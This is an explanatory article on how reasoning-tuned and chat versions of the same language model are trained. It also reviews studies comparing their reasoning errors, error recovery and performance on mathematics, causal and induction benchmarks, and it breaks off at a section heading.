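# Reasoning-tuned and chat versions of the same language model: reasoning errors, perception and unfinished answers

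## What separates a reasoning-tuned model from the chat version of the same model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and appends it, repeating until the response is complete. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and documents. This produces the base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

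Everything after that is post-training, and many developers now end it with two versions of one base model. The chat version, labeled "Instruct" or "non-thinking", answers more or less directly. The reasoning-tuned version, labeled "Thinking" or "Reasoning", first writes a reasoning trace. This is working text, often thousands of tokens long, in which the model tries an approach, checks it and perhaps drops it before answering. Researchers like to compare these matched pairs because both versions have the same architecture, size and pretraining, so any difference in their mistakes should come from the reasoning training. That inference is less certain than it seems because of how developers make each version.

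### Imitation, distillation and reward

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate written responses. For a problem x and a written solution y, training raises the sum of log π(y_t | x, y_<t) over all tokens of the solution, where π is the probability that the model gives to token y_t after reading the problem and the tokens before it. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this objective as a loss, with the sign flipped. The model learns to write short answers or long worked solutions depending on its training examples, so SFT alone can produce a model that writes reasoning traces.

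Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher model. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from responses the teacher has already generated, which amounts to SFT on machine-written examples. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own response, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards those the teacher would have given at the same point. The usual measure of the gap between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree.

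In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or by running code against tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely, without needing an example solution. People who credit "reasoning training" with something usually mean RLVR.

### One step of reinforcement learning

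The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known version of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One training step on one question works as follows.

The model writes a group of 16 answers to the same question. The answers differ because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. DeepSeek first set the output cap, the maximum number of tokens for one response, at 32,768 and later doubled it. A rule-based checker then rewards each answer for a correct final result and, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning inside the designated tags.

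Next comes the advantage, a number for how much better an answer did than its siblings. For answer i with reward r_i in a group with rewards r_1 to r_G:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. (If all 16 follow the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out.) Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

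Finally, the training algorithm changes the network's weights to raise the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lower it for those in answers with a negative one. It clips the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to change that probability by much in one update. A penalty term also discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek used 32 questions and 512 answers per step, for 10,400 steps.

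Adhinarta and colleagues note that every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces an invalid inference if the trace containing it reaches the right number, and discourages sound steps if a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong. The method still works because, over many thousands of attempts, habits that raise the chance of a correct answer, such as checking an intermediate result, appear more often in the correct attempts. But the reward doesn't measure the quality of individual steps, so a higher score on final answers is only indirect evidence that the model makes fewer reasoning errors.

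### Two checkpoints from one base

DeepSeek's models are the clearest case of a pair with separate weights. The company made both the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no SFT. R1-Zero solved competition mathematics well, and its answers grew longer during training although length was not part of the reward. It was also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one trace.

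The model that DeepSeek built for general use, R1, therefore went through a longer pipeline:

1. The company collected thousands of "cold-start" examples, traces in a conversational style, to give the model a readable way of reasoning before the main training.
2. It ran reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards above and an extra reward for staying in one language. That extra reward slightly lowered performance, and DeepSeek kept it for the sake of readability.
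3. It sampled new answers, kept the good ones, and ran SFT on them together with data that has nothing to do with reasoning, such as writing tasks.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to the rule-based checks.

R1 and V3 thus differ by a whole pipeline of SFT and reinforcement learning. V3, the chat version, also helped to train the reasoning-tuned R1. DeepSeek had V3 judge pairs of responses to produce the 66,000 preference pairs used for R1's helpfulness reward.

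### One model with a switch

In spring 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team instead combined a thinking and a non-thinking mode in a single set of weights, as described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). For the largest models, the first two stages of training resemble R1's: a cold start on long traces, then reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with automatic checks. The third stage, "thinking mode fusion", is another round of SFT on a mix of thinking and non-thinking examples. To produce the thinking examples, the team has the model answer the cold-start problems again and keeps only the good responses. The non-thinking examples are a curated set of direct answers to tasks such as coding, mathematics, translation and creative writing. A last stage of reinforcement learning covers more than 20 kinds of task, including switching modes when instructed.

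Text alone switches the model between thinking and non-thinking modes. A user can add the flag /think or /no_think to a message. In non-thinking mode the response contains an empty, closed reasoning block, and a developer can force that mode by inserting this block before the model starts to write. The model then continues from text in which the reasoning appears to be over.

Qwen3's smaller models, which researchers on a budget often use, were trained differently. The five dense models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and one mid-sized sparse model skipped the four stages. They learned both modes by distillation from larger Qwen3 models, using about a tenth of the computing time. A researcher who switches Qwen3-8B between modes is therefore comparing two behaviours that it mostly copied, and any reinforcement learning behind them was applied to the larger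 models.

The Qwen team dropped the mode switch within months. In July 2025 it announced separate Instruct and Thinking models "so we can get the best quality possible", in a statement quoted by the cloud company Nebius (2025) in its notes on the release. The programmer Simon Willison called the split a reversal of April's design. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) also found that the new reasoning model drew a worse pelican on a bicycle than its chat partner, though this is anecdotal evidence from one prompt. The July Thinking checkpoints have no mode switch, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Qwen's documentation warns that the Instruct checkpoints may still write out a chain of thought unprompted on complex tasks, and recommends an output length of 16,384 tokens for most queries.

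Qwen3.5-27B again has both modes in one set of weights. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the model wrote about 1,664 tokens per response with thinking off on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With thinking on, the trace was about 8,003 tokens. Even the shorter responses are long enough for a worked solution, so on mathematics the model probably reasons in both modes, but much more with thinking on. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of how such models behave when they answer questions about images, also treats Qwen3.5 and the later Qwen3.7-Max as single models with two modes each.

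### Effort settings in 2026

By 2026 most large developers had replaced the on/off switch for reasoning with several levels of effort. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one model with three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained specialist models under separate reinforcement-learning set-ups, with different length penalties and context windows for each mode, then merged more than ten specialists into a single student model by on-policy distillation. In its own tests on knowledge and reasoning tasks, the company also used different context windows: 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max. A published gap between the modes therefore combines the effect of reasoning with the effect of a larger context window.

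For its successor, DeepSeek trained the dial directly. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) the prompt states an effort level b between 1 and 100, and the reward includes a deduction for long reasoning:

deduction = min(C_max, k(b) · ℓ / L_norm), with k(b) = k_0 · exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length, and C_max is the largest possible deduction. The deduction per token, k(b), falls exponentially as the requested effort b rises, shrinking by a factor of about 2.7 for every increase of τ in b. Training compares answers only with others at the same effort level. The public service offers three presets that use the same weights: low (b = 50), high (b = 75) and max (b = 100).

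The American companies sell the same idea but give less detail about the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five reasoning levels for that model, from low to max. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists a "none" setting for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The "none" setting arrived with GPT-5.1, and Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* reference notes that users could not turn reasoning off in earlier models.

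Anthropic's Claude models also have five effort levels. According to Anthropic's *Effort* page, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, while developers can disable it in the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below. Anthropic describes thinking as adaptive, so even when it is always on, the model determines for each request whether to write a trace and how long to make it. Lower effort levels also lead to fewer and terser tool calls.

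With this packaging, users can no longer turn off reasoning in some of the strongest commercial models, so outside researchers cannot build matched pairs from them and have to use smaller models from the same families or models with public weights.

### The Qwen3-VL recipe

Qwen3-VL is a public model family that takes images as input and comes in reasoning-tuned and chat versions at every size. It joins a Qwen3 language model to a vision encoder, a network that turns pictures and video frames into visual tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the post-training stage by stage.

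Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first, on about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only and the rest with images or video. The Qwen team makes one pass at a length of 32,000 tokens and a second at up to 256,000. The variants split at this stage: future Instruct models train on direct responses in a standard format, while future Thinking models train on responses that spell out a chain of thought.

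The two variants were trained on different problems as well as different styles of answer. The Thinking models start from their own cold-start collection, half text and half vision-language, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and multi-step agent tasks. The team filtered it for difficulty by keeping problems that baseline models often failed or answered at length. For mathematics problems with a picture, it removed every item that a Qwen3 model without thinking could solve from the text alone. It also removed responses with wrong results, heavy repetition or obvious guesswork.

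In the second stage, the team distilled a stronger teacher model into the student, first off-policy and then on-policy. It used only text and trained only the language model, and it reports large improvements in reasoning on both text and image tasks. Text-only training can evidently improve reasoning about images, but it gives the model no practice in perceiving them.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, in two parts. Reasoning RL uses about 30,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and visual grounding (pointing to the right region of an image), all with answers that rules or code can check. The team sampled 16 responses to each image problem from an early version of its largest model and discarded the problem if all 16 failed. It then sampled 16 responses from each model in training and dropped problems with a pass rate above 90%. Responses to very hard or very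 easy problems show little or no spread in reward, so the model learns little or nothing from them. The algorithm is SAPO, another policy-gradient method.

General RL then trains the model to follow instructions and match human users' preferences. Rules score the answers where possible, and other Qwen models judge the rest against a reference answer. Much of this stage trains perception directly, with tasks such as captioning, reading text in images, parsing documents and telling the time from a clock face. The team also built problems to correct bad habits from SFT, including some where the model must count objects in pictures that don't contain the expected number.

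The report describes both parts of the reinforcement learning for the series as a whole and gives no separate schedule for Instruct and Thinking. Both versions also share a base model whose pretraining data already included more than 12 million synthetic reasoning samples with images and long chains of thought.

### What a matched pair isolates

Suppose the Thinking model of a Qwen3-VL pair beats the Instruct model by ten points on a mathematics test. The extra points could come from the harder SFT problems, from imitating long traces, from reinforcement learning that acted on those traces, or from the additional tokens the model writes during the test. Comparing the two scores can't separate these causes, because models with separate checkpoints can differ in their whole recipe. Nor is it a comparison of training with and without reinforcement learning, since chat variants usually get reinforcement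 learning too.

| Comparison | Example | Stays the same | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two checkpoints | DeepSeek-V3 and R1; Qwen3-VL Instruct and Thinking | Base model, size | SFT data, often distillation and reinforcement learning, length of output |
| Switch | Qwen3-32B with thinking off and on | All weights | The cue for the mode, the trace |
| Effort setting | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 50 and 100 | All weights | The stated effort, mostly the length of the trace |
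| Before and after one training stage | Successive Olmo 3 checkpoints | Everything up to that stage | That stage |

Switching one model between reasoning and chat modes removes differences in training, because the same weights produce both answers. Any gap between the scores then comes from writing the trace and from whatever the mode cue does to the style of the answer. This is a cleaner experiment, but it doesn't measure the full effect of reasoning training. Both modes use weights trained with reinforcement learning, so if that training also improved the model's direct answers, both scores rise and the gap doesn't include the improvement.

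Comparing a model's thinking and non-thinking modes can also exaggerate what a user gains by choosing reasoning, because the non-thinking mode may be weaker than a dedicated chat model would be. Developers have to train the non-thinking mode too, with its own data and, in DeepSeek-V4, its own length penalty, and they may do it badly. The Qwen team's remark about quality in July 2025 suggests that combining the modes had made at least one of them worse, though the team did not specify which in that statement.

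Adhinarta and colleagues found that a training method improved a Qwen3 model's mathematics mostly by carrying thinking-mode behaviour over into its non-thinking mode. The student was the model with thinking off, and the teacher was a copy with thinking on that could also see the reference solution. The method's inventors had credited the gains to the teacher's access to that solution, but removing it hardly changed the teacher's probabilities. The training largely brought out behaviour the model already had rather than teaching it a new skill.

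To measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, researchers need to compare the same model just before and just after that stage. Few developers release both checkpoints, but the Olmo 3 family includes them, and *Reasoning Shift* compares its successive post-training checkpoints for this purpose.

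## Does the reasoning-tuned version make fewer reasoning errors?

Researchers measure how common an error is by its rate, which is how often it occurs per question asked, or by its share, which is the fraction of all failures it accounts for. One version of a model can have a lower rate of an error than another version but a higher share.

Suppose the chat and reasoning-tuned versions of a model answer the same 100 questions about images. The chat version fails 24 through reasoning errors (invalid inferences, bad plans or wrong calculations made from correctly read information) and 16 through perception errors (misreadings of the image). The reasoning-tuned version fails 10 through reasoning errors and 16 through perception errors. Perception errors rise from 40% of failures (16 of 40) to 62% (16 of 26) only because reasoning errors fell, so the higher share doesn't mean that reasoning training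 damaged the model's perception. A developer can use the shares to decide what to fix next, but needs the error rates over all 100 questions to tell whether training made an error rarer.

Error rates can also mislead, because reasoning-tuned models write much longer traces. A judge who marks a trace as faulty when it contains at least one invalid step will mark long traces more often. If each step goes wrong independently with probability p, a trace of n steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. That is 26% for ten steps at 3% each and about 40% for fifty steps at 1% each, even though the second model makes a third as many errors per step. Whether the extra errors do harm depends on whether the model corrects them before it answers.

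### 15,282 traces and a model as judge

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, counted errors per question for 15 open-weight models from seven families, each with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight text-only models answered about 350 questions from each of three text benchmarks, and seven vision-language models answered about 350 from each of three image benchmarks (300 for MathVista), producing 15,282 traces in total. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was then given each question with its correct answer and the model's full output, and marked each label on a list as present or absent.

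Text-only traces and traces about images each have seven failure labels, four of which they share. A logical failure is an invalid inference, a contradiction or a non sequitur. A shortcut skips a necessary step. Post-hoc rationalization is reasoning that looks as if the model worked backwards from its answer, and a lucky guess is a correct answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning. In text-only traces, the judge also looked for factual errors (including arithmetic mistakes), misread questions and gaps in knowledge. Traces about images had three visual labels instead. A trace can have several of these labels, even if its final answer is right.

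To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers had three other models label 600 of the MATH-500 traces. Average agreement was between 83.7% and 88.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.46 and 0.56, which is usually considered moderate. The researchers also checked 120 traces by hand for six behaviours, such as self-correction, and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of 720 decisions. Both checks used text-only traces, and the manual one didn't cover the failure labels, so the failure counts for image questions have the least support.

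I would be more worried about the judge's access to the correct answer.

A wrong final answer can lead a grader to look for the step that caused it. Based on the published counts, GPT-4o found a logical failure in about 83% of the wrong text-only answers and 12% of the right ones, so a model's failure rate largely follows its accuracy. Comparing the two variants is therefore most informative where they are about equally accurate.

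The two groups of models are also not perfectly matched. The 15 models include only five matched pairs: Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL, InternVL3.5, Qwen3-4B and Olmo 3 7B. The others include two reasoning-tuned models with no partner and a base model standing in for a chat variant. Nyandwi and colleagues report that results from the five pairs alone are consistent with those from the whole set.

### Where logical failures fell and where they rose

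| Benchmark | Content | Logical failures, chat | Logical failures, reasoning-tuned | Accuracy, chat | Accuracy, reasoning-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 55.3% | 31.9% | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| MMMU | Academic subjects with images | 53.1% | 44.6% | 52.4% | 59.2% |
| VisualPuzzles | Puzzles needing little knowledge | 72.7% | 77.6% | 29.7% | 36.5% |
| LogiQA2 | Logical arguments in text | 44.4% | 39.7% | 58.4% | 54.1% |
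| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 29.1% | 28.6% | 74.3% | 81.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in 14 fields | 41.4% | 51.1% | 51.5% | 51.4% |

The clearest drop in reasoning errors is on MathVista, but it probably overstates how much the reasoning improved. The chat variants got 33.4% of those questions wrong, and the judge found logical failures in 55.3% of their traces, so at least 21.9% of the traces combined a logical failure with a right answer. The judge also found shortcuts in 49.3% of the chat traces, against 23.2% of the reasoning-tuned ones. A judge has little to approve of when a model writes only a line or two before its answer, so part of the drop may come from the reasoning-tuned models showing their work. Accuracy, which doesn't depend on how much work a model shows, rose by about 11 points.

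The best evidence in the other direction comes from MMLU-Pro. The two groups were equally accurate there, so the judge's knowledge of the right answer can't explain why logical failures rose by almost 10 points. Post-hoc rationalization also rose, from 23.2% to 40.0%. Many MMLU-Pro questions depend on knowing a particular fact, and the judge found knowledge gaps in about 41% of traces from both groups. A model that lacks the fact and keeps writing has more chances to make an invalid inference, though the study didn't test this explanation.

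Factual and arithmetic errors were less common in the reasoning-tuned models than in the chat versions on all three text benchmarks. On MATH-500, which consists of competition mathematics problems, these errors fell from 24.0% to 16.7%, but the share of traces with a logical failure, meaning an invalid inference, barely changed.

### Recovery after an error

Reasoning-tuned models could still be more accurate if they more often reached the right answer after a mistake. Nyandwi and colleagues propose this as a second route to accuracy, besides making fewer mistakes in the first place. They measure it with a recovery rate:

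recovery rate = P(correct answer | at least one failure label)

The reasoning-tuned models had a recovery rate of 40.8% on MATH-500, compared with 17.8% for the chat models. Their rate was also more than twice that of the chat models on VisualPuzzles and MMLU-Pro. The two groups had about the same recovery rate on MathVista and MMMU, where the researchers attribute the gains to fewer failures. The chat models recovered more often on LogiQA2.

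The trouble is that "lucky guess" is one of the seven failure labels. A lucky guess is correct by definition, so every one of them counts as a recovery, whether or not the model noticed or repaired anything. On all six benchmarks, the group with more lucky guesses also has the higher recovery rate:

| Benchmark | Lucky guesses, chat | Lucky guesses, reasoning-tuned | Recovery rate, chat | Recovery rate, reasoning-tuned | Accuracy minus lucky guesses, chat | Accuracy minus lucky guesses, reasoning-tuned |
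| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVista | 27.0% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 45.9% | 39.6% | 65.6% |
| MMMU | 18.3% | 11.5% | 33.8% | 32.9% | 34.1% | 47.7% |
| VisualPuzzles | 5.1% | 15.1% | 8.4% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 21.4% |
| LogiQA2 | 11.8% | 4.4% | 24.5% | 11.1% | 46.6% | 49.7% |
| MATH-500 | 3.6% | 7.9% | 17.8% | 40.8% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.7% | 6.6% | 6.3% | 16.8% | 48.8% | 44.8% |

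The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much recovery is left without the lucky guesses. Traces with no failure label were right 96–99% of the time. Taking 98%, and writing R for the recovery rate and F for the fraction of traces with at least one failure label:

accuracy = R · F + 0.98 · (1 − F)

On MATH-500, the reasoning-tuned models have an accuracy of 0.814 and an R of 0.408, so F is about 0.29 and R · F is about 0.118. That is roughly 12 recoveries per 100 questions, of which 8 are lucky guesses. The chat models have about 5 recoveries per 100 questions, of which 3 or 4 are lucky guesses. Removing the lucky guesses from both the recoveries and the failures lowers the recovery rate to about 19% for the reasoning-tuned models and 6% for the chat models.

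So the measure mostly counts lucky guesses, but the advantage it was meant to detect seems to remain when they are removed. On MathVista, the same calculation shows an advantage that doesn't appear in the published rates, at about 22% against 7%. The amounts are small, though. On MATH-500, the reasoning-tuned models lead by 7 points, of which lucky guesses account for about 4 and other recoveries for about 2. Some of these other "recoveries" are also correct answers with a skipped step, so there was no error to repair. Long traces are also hard for the judge to classify, since one that tries a wrong approach before finding the right one could count as either a lucky guess or a real recovery.

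Among traces with a failure label, those in which the model corrected itself were right 39 percentage points more often. This is weaker support for the recovery explanation than it looks, because the comparison uses the same definition of recovery. In the text-only traces, 46.2% of lucky guesses contained a self-correction, compared with 24.0% of traces with sound reasoning.

### The habits that training amplifies

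Reasoning training makes three behaviors much more common, according to the same labels. Self-correction appeared in 21–55% of reasoning-tuned traces, depending on the benchmark, and in 3–15% of chat traces. Hypothesis testing, where the model considers several possibilities, appeared in 22–52% of reasoning-tuned traces and 4–18% of chat traces. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 25–85% and 4–28%, respectively. Longer traces leave more room for all three behaviors, but most of the gaps remained when the researchers compared traces of similar length. The pattern also appears in Olmo 3 before any reinforcement learning, and in Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters.

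To find out which habits accompany correct answers, Nyandwi and colleagues define the "lift" of a behaviour b:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

In text-only traces, the three amplified habits have low lift: +12.4 points for self-correction, +1.0 for hypothesis testing and −13.9 for expressed uncertainty. Using the right domain knowledge has a lift of +80.3, and confidence calibration, meaning confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning, has +79.6. Reasoning-tuned models showed calibrated confidence about as often as chat models. The researchers conclude that training mainly amplifies habits that look like careful thought and does little for those most closely tied to being right.

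The calibration figure is questionable. By the study's definition, a model that reasons badly but expresses doubt is well calibrated. The judge found expressed uncertainty in 30.8% of the wrong text-only traces, yet it called only 0.6% of wrong traces calibrated. It seems to have used the label largely to approve traces that reached the correct answer. The researchers argue that the label can't simply reflect a correct answer, because only 3.4% of lucky guesses received it. But the same judge identified the lucky guesses and rated calibration, and it could see the correct answer while doing both. It may have withheld the calibrated label from any trace it considered poor.

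Difficulty also distorts the lift of self-correction, because models correct themselves more on hard questions, which they more often get wrong. To control for this, the researchers sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from both variants of Qwen3-4B and compared traces of the same problem. Traces with self-correction were right more often by 27 percentage points in the reasoning-tuned variant, close to the 31 points for calibration, but by only 8 points in the chat variant. Expressed uncertainty made no difference in the reasoning-tuned variant. Self-correction therefore does seem to be a useful product of the training, at least for this model on mathematics, and hedging a by-product.

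A prompting experiment also linked hedging to lower accuracy. When the researchers told the reasoning-tuned Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. A prompt that encouraged calibrated confidence, relevant knowledge and awareness of missing information raised accuracy to 90.6% and 62.0%, and cut logical failures on MATH-500 from 31.0% to 25.2%. Each prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

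### DeepSeek's pair on physics problems

The drop in reasoning errors is bigger for a larger pair of models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1. In *Symbolic or Numerical?*, Dan, Cai and Wang (2025) gave both models 193 textbook problems from the SciBench benchmark in fundamental physics, thermodynamics and classical dynamics. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value. A language model then sorted the wrong solutions by the skill that had failed.

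| Type of error, without worked examples in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical decomposition (breaking the problem into the right parts) | 36 | 7 |
| Calculation | 17 | 6 |
| Identifying assumptions | 10 | 6 |

Decomposition errors fell from about 19 to about 4 per 100 problems. Errors in identifying assumptions fell from 10 to 6, but their share of all errors in these three categories doubled from 16% to 32% because the total fell more steeply.

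Average accuracy rose from 59.5% for V3 to 75.9% for R1. R1 probably led in all three fields, although the published scores put V3 ahead on classical dynamics, 65.2% to 62.5%. V3's scores for classical dynamics and thermodynamics were probably swapped. The classical dynamics set has 56 problems, and no whole number of correct answers out of 56 gives 65.2%. Getting 43 of the 66 thermodynamics problems right does give 65.2%, and V3's listed thermodynamics score of 50.0% would fit 28 of 56.

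Dan and colleagues connect R1's success to its tendency to derive a formula in symbols and insert the numbers at the end, whereas V3 mostly inserted numbers at each step. But working in symbols can't be essential, because a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 worked with numbers in 73.6% of its correct solutions and still averaged 72.4%. R1 also wrote about 14,700 tokens per problem, compared with about 4,000 for V3, so it had more room to plan and check whichever method it used.

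### Fewer surplus causes, more missing ones

On a task about causes, the reasoning-tuned version in the same pair of models makes fewer errors of one type but more of another. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) builds the test from Mealy machines, which are simple systems with a fixed set of states. At each step the machine reads some true-or-false inputs, produces an output and moves to its next state according to fixed rules. Because the rules are fully known, software can compute the right answers.

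The first task is to simulate the machine. The second is to work backwards from an output to the smallest set of inputs it depended on. Suppose a program puts a code change on hold whenever the reviewer has not approved it. The tests passed, but the reviewer did not approve the change, so the program put it on hold. Only the missing approval is a cause, because the program would still have put the change on hold if the tests had failed. A model can go wrong by also listing the test result (a surplus cause) or by leaving out the missing approval (an omitted cause).

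R1 got 96.0% of steps right in simulation, compared with 75.3% for V3. Its lead was smaller on the second task. The figures below cover only steps where at least one input was necessary. They include DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model that can run with or without reasoning.

| | V3 | R1 | V3.2, reasoning off | V3.2, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps with exactly the right causes | 21.0% | 32.1% | 24.4% | 24.8% |
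| Steps with all the right causes plus surplus ones | 69.5% | 19.1% | 73.2% | 11.1% |
| Precision (listed causes that were necessary) | 47.2% | 65.4% | 48.2% | 66.1% |
| Recall (necessary causes that the model listed) | 90.3% | 62.3% | 98.4% | 42.0% |

Reasoning removed most of the surplus causes but led to more omissions. For V3.2, the two changes nearly cancelled out, so the model got barely more steps right, although a count of surplus causes alone would have shown a large improvement.

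The chat variants' high recall does not show better causal reasoning. In a related test, V3.2 copied the full condition for the machine's move on 73.9% of these steps with reasoning off, compared with 19.7% with reasoning on. That condition always includes the necessary inputs, so copying it guarantees that none are missing. Holzer and colleagues describe the reasoning models as trying out alternative inputs by brute force. This lets them discard irrelevant causes, but they also discard necessary ones.

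Some of the omissions may instead be unfinished or unreadable answers, since a response without a usable final answer scores zero. V3.2's simulation results are some evidence of this. With reasoning on, it got 77.8% of steps and 77.4% of whole simulations right. The two figures would be this close only if nearly every response either was fully correct or scored zero, as would happen if about a fifth had no usable answer. The pattern is weaker for R1, which got 96.0% of steps and 88.0% of whole simulations right.

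Reasoning helped far more on steps where no input mattered. Across all steps, including these, R1 was right 69.8% of the time and V3 6.3%. But "no input mattered" is usually the right answer. One small model that gave this answer every time scored 78.2%, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well a model identifies causes.

### Logic questions that reward shortcuts

In the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, the chat models clearly beat the reasoning-tuned models on only one benchmark, LogiQA2, scoring 58.4% against 54.1%. The researchers explain that its questions reward quick recognition of an argument's structure. Chat models took shortcuts in 34.2% of their traces, against 20.3% for the reasoning-tuned models, and the shortcuts often worked. On such questions, reasoning at length may only give a model more chances to abandon the right answer.

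The chat models were more accurate on LogiQA2, but they also had higher rates of all seven failures labeled by the judge, including logical failures, misread questions and factual errors. Their rate of lucky guesses was 7.4 points higher, which is more than their lead in accuracy. Counting only correct answers that the judge didn't label lucky, the reasoning-tuned models were ahead by 49.7% to 46.6%. Whether that counts as better reasoning depends on how one regards short answers in which a model recognizes the right pattern without justifying it. The judge may label these lucky, but a model that produces them reliably has learned something useful.

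### Games with hidden rules

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim in favour of chat models in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested induction, which means inferring a general rule from examples. The models read short records of play from chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack, and had to state the rules behind them. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as one for a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o compared each proposed rule with the real one three times, and the majority verdict counted.

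Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. The four chat models did better than the four reasoning models on the invented rules in every game. Chat models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time on one invented chess rule, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

Jin and colleagues explain the result with a model of how errors spread through a trace. Let e_k be the distance between the model's current belief and the truth after step k. In simplified form:

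e_k = (1 − γα) · e_(k−1) + γ · noise

Here α is how well the current sub-question bears on the problem, and γ is how strongly the model updates on its answer. A good sub-question (α near 1) shrinks the error, an irrelevant one (α near 0) leaves the old error in place and adds noise, and a misleading one (α below 0) makes the error grow. From this the paper derives an ideal length of reasoning, beyond which further steps do harm. That result requires additional assumptions about how the quality of the steps varies, because if α, γ and the amount of noise stay the same throughout, the expected squared error moves steadily in one direction.

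In the same study, two annotators sorted the failed traces of three reasoning models by cause. Misapplied arithmetic was the most common, accounting for 40–61% of failures depending on the game and model. The models treated card suits or chess pieces as numbers and looked for a formula. In other failures, they generalized from too few examples or made up rules that the record didn't support. The models may have picked up the arithmetic habit because they learned to reason largely on mathematics problems, where it often earns a reward.

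However, these percentages are shares of failures, and the researchers give them only for reasoning models. Without the same count for chat models, nobody can tell whether reasoning training made misapplied arithmetic more common.

The comparison also doesn't use matched pairs. The model labeled DeepSeek-R1 had 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The test also compared Grok-2 with the smaller Grok-3-Mini, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max with QwQ-32B. Size could explain much of the gap in these cases. It is less likely to explain why OpenAI's o3 also did worse than the chat models, but o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning training. In addition, GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested.

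A second experiment gives better evidence that the form of the reasoning matters, because it changed the instructions and kept the models the same. The researchers gave the reasoning models a template for breaking down the task, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on several invented rules in chess and the dice game rose by 20–40%, and the reasoning models overtook the chat models in most games. The reasoning models could evidently find many of these rules, but their usual way of reasoning kept them from doing so.

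## How much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning?

In the Olmo 3 family, the behaviors that distinguish reasoning traces appear before reinforcement learning begins. Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o label 1,443 responses from two 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, Think and Instruct, both saved right after supervised fine-tuning. The Think checkpoint corrected itself in 34.5% of its traces, compared with 1.0% for Instruct. The gaps were similar for hypothesis testing (22.7% against 1.0%) and expressed uncertainty (33.1% against 1.0%). The self-correction label is more trustworthy than most in the study, with a kappa between 0.53 and 0.82 for GPT-4o's agreement with three other judges.

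The 1.0% is more striking because the Instruct checkpoint was built from the Think checkpoint rather than the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that develops Olmo, took the Think checkpoint after SFT and trained it on about 2.2 million further examples with the reasoning traces removed. Self-correction was therefore added by one round of imitation training and almost entirely removed by a second, and neither round used a reward.

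### Olmo 3 after each stage

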